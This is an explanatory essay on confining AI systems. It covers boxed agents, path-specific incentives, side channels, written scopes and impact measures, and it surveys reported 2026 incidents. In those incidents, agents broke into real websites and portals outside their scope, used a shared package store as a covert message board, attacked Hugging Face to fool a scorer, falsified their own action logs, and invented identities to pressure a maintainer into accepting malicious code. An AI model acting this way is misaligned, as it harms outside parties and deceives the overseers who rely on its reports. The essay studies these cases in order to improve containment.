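*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent whose reward ends before the person who reads its answers can act on them outside. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends automatically before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn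 zero reward.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside the room can't increase those rewards.

This holds only if the agent has correct beliefs about its reward. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number. Cohen and colleagues point out that this belief could fit all the agent's experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

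Their solution makes BoMAI favour explanations that need little memory while an episode is running. They call an explanation benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. An explanation that links reward to such events needs memory to track them during the episode, whereas under a benign one they can be computed after the episode ends. If an explanation needs ℓ memory cells during an episode, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, 20 extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million.

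The safety theorem rests on several assumptions, including that BoMAI starts with a set of possible explanations that contains the true one and that nobody tampers with the computer. Another is that every explanation that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer only modest evidence for this last assumption. Among better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory.

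Given these assumptions, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign explanations approaches 1. The theorem gives no time by which this happens. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same agent, still makes only informal claims about the period before then. The main one is that long before BoMAI knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, it should learn that an open door means no more reward. Nobody could build this agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with a huge number of alternatives.

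BoMAI may know a great deal about the person in the room. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a correct answer helps it only if the operator can tell that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider deception inside the room dangerous. If an answer turns out to be wrong, operators can return with a better understanding of the problem and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

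They worry more that BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

This is less reassuring when the operator doesn't realise anything is wrong. If BoMAI convinces a chemist that a thallium compound is safe to handle, the chemist may send the recipe to a factory, even though BoMAI's reward was final before the chemist opened the door and it gains nothing from what happens next.

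The developers have to specify the room, the door and the moment when the reward ends, all of which they can describe physically, without mentioning how people think. For many tasks, though, the reward depends on human judgment, because the operator has to judge the answer. Cohen and colleagues allow an automatic judge for simple tasks, so a boxed theorem prover could work with a proof checker and no operator.

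### Leaving one path out of the score

A sealed room cuts the agent off from everything outside. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, instead remove the agent's incentive to act through one chosen part of the world. They call that part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as a person's political beliefs might be.

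For the materials designer, the delicate part could be the chemists' enthusiasm. In a diagram where each arrow means that one thing affects another, arrows run from the designer's proposal to the crystal's measured conductivity, and from there to the laboratory's score. Arrows also run from the proposal to the chemists' enthusiasm, and from there to the score.

Such a diagram allows an incentive to control enthusiasm exactly when a path runs from the system's action, through enthusiasm, to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether the system's reward would be affected if it could choose its effect on enthusiasm separately from all its other effects. The paper also proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through that outcome.

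To remove the incentive, the developers score each proposal as if enthusiasm were at the level it would have reached after a default action, such as proposing nothing. Suppose a plain proposal gets 6 points for conductivity and 1 for enthusiasm, while a showy one gets 5 and 4. Under an ordinary score, the showy proposal wins by 9 to 7. If the default level of enthusiasm is worth 1 point, both proposals get 1 point for enthusiasm under the new score, so the plain one wins by 7 to 6 and the designer gains nothing by being showy.

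An ordinary designer chooses its proposal a to maximise U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the enthusiasm that the proposal produces. The new objective is U(a, Z(d)), where d is the default action. If the designer acts over several steps, the developers also have to remove the arrow from conductivity to enthusiasm, because the designer could otherwise excite the chemists indirectly through good measurements. They leave the arrows out of enthusiasm in place, so the system can respond if the chemists' enthusiasm changes for some other reason.

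Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If the developers compute the reward as if the person always stayed on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short way, and it has no incentive to help them out.

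The developers must decide which part of the world is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call "a complicated ethical decision." Specifying the chemists' enthusiasm, unlike specifying the door of a sealed room, requires describing people. The developers also need to measure that enthusiasm and estimate what it would have been after the default action. Experiments generally can't provide this estimate when effects unfold over several steps, so the developers need a simulation or further assumptions. The designer itself might work without a model of people, but its training would depend on one.

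### An effect without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating the readers' interests as delicate. Removing the incentive to change those interests slowed the change without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But the interests still changed, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the change even if the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

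The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this combination to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions, but they don't know how to prove that anything is stable. If the stories that interest readers most also happen to make them more extreme, a recommender that is good at picking interesting stories can radicalise them.

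The materials designer could have a similar effect. The new score doesn't reward it for exciting chemists, but the crystals that conduct best may excite them anyway. Laboratories might then rush to produce a promising crystal before anyone has checked whether it is toxic.

A penalty on total change would discourage the system from having the effect, but Krueger and colleagues warn that this is often worse than removing the incentive to have it. People should be able to change their minds when they see good evidence. If the developers penalised the designer for every change in the chemists' beliefs, the designer would have a reason to withhold its best crystal.

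## Side channels and agents that leave their scope

Limits on knowledge, outputs and incentives treat an AI system as something that takes in a question and returns an answer, but running the system has other effects. While the theorem prover looks for a proof, its processor draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and takes up time on machines that other programs also use. The prover's formal description leaves out these effects, so a rule written in terms of that description doesn't cover them.

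A side channel is a route by which a system affects or learns about the world other than its intended inputs and outputs. Security engineers mostly worry about side channels that leak secrets. For example, a lock's specification might be to accept one eight-letter code and reject all others, out of 26^8 (about 209 billion) possible codes. If the program compares letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. Somebody with an accurate clock can therefore find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. A program that always compares all eight letters meets the same specification without this weakness.

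A system could also send information through a side channel. If the prover worked hard in some seconds and idled in others, anyone watching the electricity meter could read one bit a second. That is 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of text, even if the prover's official output were a single verdict. The operators could make the computer draw constant power, but they would have to anticipate the problem and pay for the wasted electricity.

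Side channels can also carry information in the other direction. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI found that, despite its initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent built on a general language model has already learned a lot about organisations and the people in them. A prover trained only on formal proofs might come across the same traces but would have much less information to connect them to.

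### Circuits that used unlisted physics

A system can use physical effects without any knowledge of physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes using artificial evolution to design a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. A computer generated 50 random circuit plans, loaded each onto a real programmable chip and scored how differently the chip responded to the two tones. It then combined and mutated the better plans, tested the results, and repeated the process for thousands of generations.

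Thompson gave the circuit 100 of the chip's cells and no clock, the regular pulse that engineers normally use to keep a circuit's parts in step. Evolution still produced a circuit that separated the tones. When he fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, he found that fixing some cells with no wired path to the output made the circuit perform worse. These cells were presumably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The design also worked less well on a different part of the same chip.

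*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. Some of the circuits scored well without generating a signal, because they picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

Bird and Layzell had specified which components evolution could use. Their specification didn't mention the computers in the room, but the search could exploit them because it tested every candidate on real hardware. Both experiments needed only random changes and a score, with no model of people or radio.

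The search could favour an unlisted effect only if the effect raised the score, which limits what these experiments imply for a prover. Radio waves from other machines don't normally change whether a proof checker accepts a proof. A time limit is more worrying if several provers share a processor. If a proof counts only when it arrives within ten minutes, a prover that uses most of the processor's time can make the others miss the limit. Developers who kept only the best-scoring versions would then be selecting for heavy processor use, even if no prover represented the others.

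### A boundary written in words

People who run AI agents often rely on a written scope, which states the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take. The prover's scope might allow it to read the Lean library, run the checker and save files in one folder. A scope may be only a few sentences in the agent's prompt. Unless someone also restricts the agent's access, it stays within scope only if it follows those sentences.

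In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the contents to fit its working memory, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). It began deleting emails and did not stop when she told it to, so she had to run to her computer.

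That scope was clear, and the task was ordinary office work. SmarterArticles also describes an October study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. That figure depends on which agents and tasks the researchers chose, so it isn't a general rate, but it suggests that Yue's experience was not a freak accident.

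Several more serious incidents in 2026 happened during security tests, and they do not divide cleanly by company. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* separates OpenAI, whose agents worked around restrictions, from Google, Meta and Anthropic, which traced their incidents to badly configured tests. But OpenAI's models were also involved in a badly configured test, and Anthropic later disclosed that some of its agents had disobeyed an explicit instruction. For judging written scopes, asking whether each agent had an accurate scope to follow is more useful than grouping the incidents by company.

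### Scopes that were missing or wrong

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, by exploiting weaknesses in a practice system. Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for AI companies, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, and OpenAI (2026) says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise.

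Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope or limit where Claude could look for the flag, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. A first search of 141,006 runs had missed one of the four. Anthropic then ran a filter over roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. The review found no other case as severe.

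In a similar incident, Irregular mistakenly gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model got into another company's systems and made changes there.

These cases are weak evidence that agents ignore boundaries, because the agents had false information about where they were. An agent that attacks what it believes is a practice website is doing its job, and it may have no way to tell that the site belongs to a stranger. But the cases show that a scope can fail because of an error the agent didn't make, and that the failure may stay hidden for months.

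A later AISI test shows how a second barrier can help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every run that finished, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error had given both models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended. The error made the result harder to interpret, but AISI had turned the internet off for these runs, so the models couldn't reach a real company.

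### A partly clear scope

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in July in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, leaving its scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs. The runs weren't independent, so the 21% shouldn't be read as the chance that Mythos 5 oversteps. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained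 activity.

In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

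The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't specify what they could use the internet for, and nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because in other runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

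Kumar and Garrabrant's argument seems fairly strong in this case. Inventing colleagues to pressure a stranger requires a model of what persuades people, and a system without one would have had trouble thinking of the plan. The largest incident of the summer supports their argument less.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

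ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On July 8 an agent set up a message board there, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had provided the store for installing software, so using it to communicate made it an ordinary side channel.

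Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they organised large projects to learn how it worked and how to fool it. One of these projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about the scorer, and less for answers to copy. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check on run records, in which case the flags the agents already had would have passed.

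The instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in. At least one agent declined because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents may have had conflicting instructions, though. They received requests and assignments from other agents on the board, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Some may have treated a message from another agent as part of the job.

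METR acknowledges weaknesses in its investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack (nearly all the others were an internal research model), and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account of the others' behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to correct, since the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but it is less certain why the agents acted as they did.

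OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had already used the package store to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. The company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify small parts of it. Whenever they explained why, their aim was to trick the automated scorer, and none of the explanations METR saw was about deceiving a person. This may be the most important finding for confinement, because banning the agents from modeling humans would not have removed that reason for tampering.

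### Other clear limits that agents broke

In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents from June and classified two of them as critical. It didn't discover three of the four until August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, also stresses how late the critical cases were discovered.

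In the clearest case, an agent knew it wasn't allowed to use the web but still reached outside services. It kept developing its method for reaching them even after it had found another way to answer and after it had finished the task. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation of these incidents, that agents overstep only because they are trying so hard to finish.

In another case, a government website blocked a model's request for hospital-bed data. The model kept trying until it obtained 24 years of records. Ethical doubts appeared in its reasoning at several stages, but it carried on.

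A third agent's scope was less explicit. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't provided and spent money from it on something it needed for its task. It considered whether it had permission and decided that it did, because the wallet's details were public. It then argued that somebody would probably steal the money anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned the wallet.

According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on October 9 that one of its agents had submitted a federal form against instructions. Agents had also sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

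Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed both public and non-public files. Only the agent's instructions would show whether it ignored a clear scope or misread an unclear one. The difference hardly matters to the portal's operators, since they never gave the agent permission.

### Measuring the problem in simulation

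Real incidents aren't a reliable basis for estimating how often agents leave their scope, because people find only some of them and each has its own circumstances. After the July incident, AISI built a simulation in which a model could attempt the same sort of attack without touching a live system, and again switched off the cyber filters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain (the outside code that programs rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

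AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly limit the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. So an unclear scope doesn't explain all of the behaviour, though the clearer wording may have helped, since Astra completed such attacks only occasionally.

Astra also often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reply of "no" would have tested more cleanly whether the model respects a boundary, but the reply used was realistic, since plenty of users do tell their agents to use their judgement.

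The percentages don't predict how often Astra would do this in normal use. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the models started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may push a model towards more extreme methods. AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently when it notices that its surroundings are simulated. The 29.2% figure could be too high if Astra thought that nobody real was at risk, or too low if it suspected a test and behaved better than usual.

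OpenAI reports an apparently opposite result. In realistic browsing and office settings, it found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, take excessive access or get around controls. Both findings could well be right, because a model may handle a spreadsheet more carefully than its predecessor and still be more inclined, or more able, to break out of a hard security exercise. A single score for how well a model keeps to its scope would hide this difference.

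In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico also links the decision to unauthorised attacks of this kind.

### How a score can teach agents to overstep

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that training may have encouraged the Hugging Face attack. According to Financiarul's account of his argument, if a scoring program doesn't detect cheating, the agent still gets the reward and becomes more likely to cheat next time.

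Some made-up numbers show why impossible tasks would make this worse. If a task has no legitimate solution, an honest attempt earns nothing. Let cheating work 20% of the time, and let the scorer notice 10% of all attempts to cheat, successful or not. With a reward of 1 for an unnoticed success and a penalty L for getting caught, cheating earns on average

0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1L.

This is positive unless L is at least 1.8, so a mild penalty isn't enough. On a task that an honest agent solves half the time, honesty earns 0.5 and cheating earns at most 0.18, so honest work would score higher even without a penalty. The written scope isn't part of this calculation, so it affects training only if the scorer can detect that an agent has broken it.

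Detection currently seems poor. In the hospital-data case, another AI model graded the agent's answers and didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

### Whether a narrow prover would do the same

These incidents involved general-purpose models that had learned about networks, companies and people before anyone gave them a scope. In many cases, the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The incidents show that a clearly stated scope can fail to confine such a model, but not that a prover trained only on formal mathematics would try to leave its scope.

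Such a prover would share some of the conditions, though. It would learn from an automatic score, and people would sometimes give it impossible tasks, because mathematicians often ask for proofs of statements that turn out to be false. It might also download its libraries from a shared store like the one at OpenAI. The big difference is that it wouldn't know how to attack a company and would struggle to learn this by trial and error.

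Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and a random change finds each step one time in 100. A search that gets credit for every step will need about 1,000 tries on average, while one that gets credit only when all ten are in place will need about 10^20. Thompson's circuits could improve gradually because a slightly better response to the tones earned a slightly better score. A prover gets no partial credit for the first step towards breaking into Hugging Face. It is much more likely to find small advantages more directly tied to its score, such as a bug in the checker or a way to get more processor time.

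This is a point in favour of confinement, but it applies to very few systems in use, because the strongest provers run on general-purpose models. Limiting the scope to Lean doesn't remove the underlying model's knowledge of other subjects.

### Enforcing a scope

AISI's main lesson from July was that containment shouldn't depend on a model not testing its limits. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a test. The prover's operators could allow connections only to the proof library and the checker, regardless of the prompt.

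Two barriers are much better than one if they fail independently. If agents ignore a written scope in 19.2% of runs and the network is misconfigured in 1%, both barriers would fail in about 0.19% of runs, or about 38 in 20,000. The number could be far higher because the barriers aren't really independent. An agent that ignores its scope may also look for gaps in the network, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

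Operators can enforce a scope with a list of permitted addresses, without describing how anyone thinks. But the list has to be right about who owns each address. If Irregular's engineers had allowed connections only to the made-up name of their practice target, the rule would still have let the model reach the real website with the same name.

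## Measuring side effects without mentioning people

A list of permitted addresses controls where a system can send data, but not what changes in the world as a result. Developers could instead measure those changes and penalise the system for them, whether or not it had an incentive to cause them. If a purely physical or mathematical formula could identify the changes that matter, a system could avoid doing harm without knowing anything about people.

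Such a formula is an impact measure. Researchers want one because nobody can list everything a system should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking vases. Its developers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would need another for every other object in the room, and they would probably forget something. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract one general penalty from the reward for the task:

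r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state to which the measure compares it. The function d measures the difference between the two, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. With a suitable β, the robot will walk around a vase, but a robot that makes omelettes will still break eggs, because the omelette earns it a large reward. Most of the difficulty is in choosing d and s′.

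### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. A factory robot that breaks a machine becomes less able to pursue any goal that involves the machine, probably including the one its developers intended but failed to write down. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a varied set of goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it what that is.

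The developers supply some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The developers then train the agent to maximise

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sums run over the auxiliary goals. The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

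Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing. If breaking a vase would leave it able to earn 10 on one and only 4 on the other, the total change is 6, which is 0.3 of the 20 it could have earned. With λ at 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.2. The agent will break it only if doing so gains more than 0.2 on its task.

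The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, although people don't usually mind an agent getting better at what they want. A penalty on losses alone would do nothing to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent expects its operators to switch it off, avoiding shutdown increases nearly all its Q-values, because it can't pursue any goal once it is off.

The formula doesn't refer to people, and developers can pick the auxiliary goals at random. But as *Be Considerate* (2021) explains, AUP tracks the agent's own ability to pursue those goals. If the materials designer's proposal poisons a town, the designer can still propose crystals as well as before, and its penalty will include the poisoning only if some auxiliary goal happens to depend on the town. Developers could also count what other agents can still achieve. That would cover the townspeople, but somebody would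 have to represent their goals.

An agent might also get around the penalty on gains by building another agent. In their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) explain that the formula applies only to the first agent's abilities, so a second agent could acquire power on its behalf. This doesn't work against a penalty on losses. Hubinger had a similar worry about STEM AI, that a confined model could create an unconfined one.

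### Leaving distant places alone

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a different test in a list of possible safeguards for a limited AI. The developers choose places unrelated to the task, such as an asteroid or part of the Earth's core, and penalise the AI for any mutual information between itself and those places. Kulveit mainly wanted to discourage the AI from acquiring resources. If the AI might mine the asteroid, knowing the AI's internal state makes it much easier to guess what has happened to the asteroid, so the AI is penalised.

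Garrabrant considered the same quantity as a test of what a system knows about people. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where X is the AI's state, Y is the asteroid's, and H is uncertainty in bits. If the asteroid could be in any of four equally likely states, its uncertainty is 2 bits. If knowing the AI's state narrows the four to two, the mutual information is 1 bit.

Mutual information doesn't quite measure impact. An AI that only photographed the asteroid would have high mutual information with it, because the AI's memory would match the asteroid. If an AI was certain to destroy the asteroid, the mutual information would be zero, since there would be no uncertainty to reduce. The developers could leave a small chance that the AI never turns on, but if that chance is 1 in 1,000, destroying the asteroid adds only about 0.011 bits.

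Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoid this problem by comparing what is likely to happen if the AI turns on with what is likely if it doesn't. One of their penalties is the largest difference

|P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

over all possible descriptions V of the world. For the destroyed asteroid, this is close to 1 however unlikely it was that the AI would stay off. Each description would contain millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. They hope that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these.

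Both tests work better for an AI that seizes resources on a huge scale than for one that designs batteries. A toxic by-product could kill workers in one factory without any predictable effect on Io or the Earth's core. Adding ordinary places to the list would create the opposite problem. A good battery soon reaches phones and cars almost everywhere, so the penalty would mostly measure how useful the battery was.

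Developers also cannot rank changes by physical size alone. Naiff and Goel retell an argument about an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and, over a billion years, shifts the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to specify what is relevant to humans. Armstrong and Levinstein also say they really want "no important impact", and that it matters little if the president's atoms end up slightly to the left.

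### Effects that come with almost any solution

Yudkowsky's fictional engineers want their AI to look for a solution with few downstream effects beyond those that come with almost any ordinary way of doing the task. His example is an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron. The broom may use water, since any way of filling the cauldron does, but a flood in the workshop counts against it because most ways of filling the cauldron don't cause one.

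This test fits a confined system better than the other two because it allows the intended benefit. If every good electrolyte changes the battery industry, the designer receives no penalty for that change.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest something similar for an AI that gives stock tips. They would compare a world in which the AI's tip made people rich with one in which a random tip happened to do so. People get rich in both worlds, so the comparison leaves only the AI's other effects.

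Yudkowsky doesn't give a formula, but one could write the idea as follows. Take a sample of ordinary solutions that do the task adequately. For each kind of effect i, let cᵢ be the amount that nearly all of them have in common, and let xᵢ be the amount that a particular solution causes. The score for that solution is

Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − cᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of that kind of effect, and lower scores are better.

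He warns that the idea is much easier to put into words than into mathematics. The AI learns its own model of the world, and the developers have to define impact before they know which concepts that model will contain. He also expects trouble if the AI minimizes its impact. It might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, so that the cure changes less.

### Choosing what to compare with

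The AI in that example has a reason to kill the patient because its baseline is a world in which it never acted, where the patient would have died of cancer. Other baselines avoid this but have problems of their own.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. Nobody can put the dish back once the person has eaten it, and the formula didn't distinguish eating lunch from destroying something. Under two of the three measures they tried, the agent therefore took the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

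If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the person eats the dish either way, and the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test, they rewarded the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A materials designer with this baseline could have a reason to sabotage a successful battery after collecting its reward.

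Turner and colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is the baseline in the AUP formula. Once the vase is off the belt, the agent can leave it alone without a penalty. But a delayed effect can escape the penalty. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing then. The developers can handle some of these cases by simulating many steps after the action and after doing nothing, assuming that the agent does nothing more in either case.

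*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that simulation doesn't fix. An agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase at that point. The penalty applies whether or not the agent later shuts the door, so the agent has no reason to shut it. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the beginning. Several of the same researchers had favoured the moment-by-moment baseline two years earlier, which suggests that neither baseline is right for every task.

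Doing nothing can also be a poor default. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash and spill any coffee inside, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee while driving normally. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues found it hard to define such defaults without referring to the task.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means for the materials designer. It could mean that the designer returns no proposal, or that the laboratory never bought it and hired another chemist. The battery industry would develop differently in each case, and predicting the difference requires information about what people would do. Some baselines include people explicitly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes one by Kosoy in which an agent hands every decision to a human, though Kosoy meant it to judge the agent's performance,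 not its side effects.

### Experiments in simulated worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny grid worlds. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In the others, it could bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or stop an object that was already moving. With 30 random auxiliary goals and a model it used to look ahead, the AUP agent got the best possible outcome in all five. An agent with no penalty failed in the crate, person and off-switch worlds. An AUP agent that couldn't look ahead also disabled the off-switch, because comparing one step at a time missed most of the effect of staying on.

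As few as five random goals were enough to avoid side effects, so a formula can prevent some harms that nobody specified. But these worlds made that easier, because the person disappeared from the grid when the agent touched them. The formula treated this loss the same way as the loss of a crate, as a change in which states the agent could reach.

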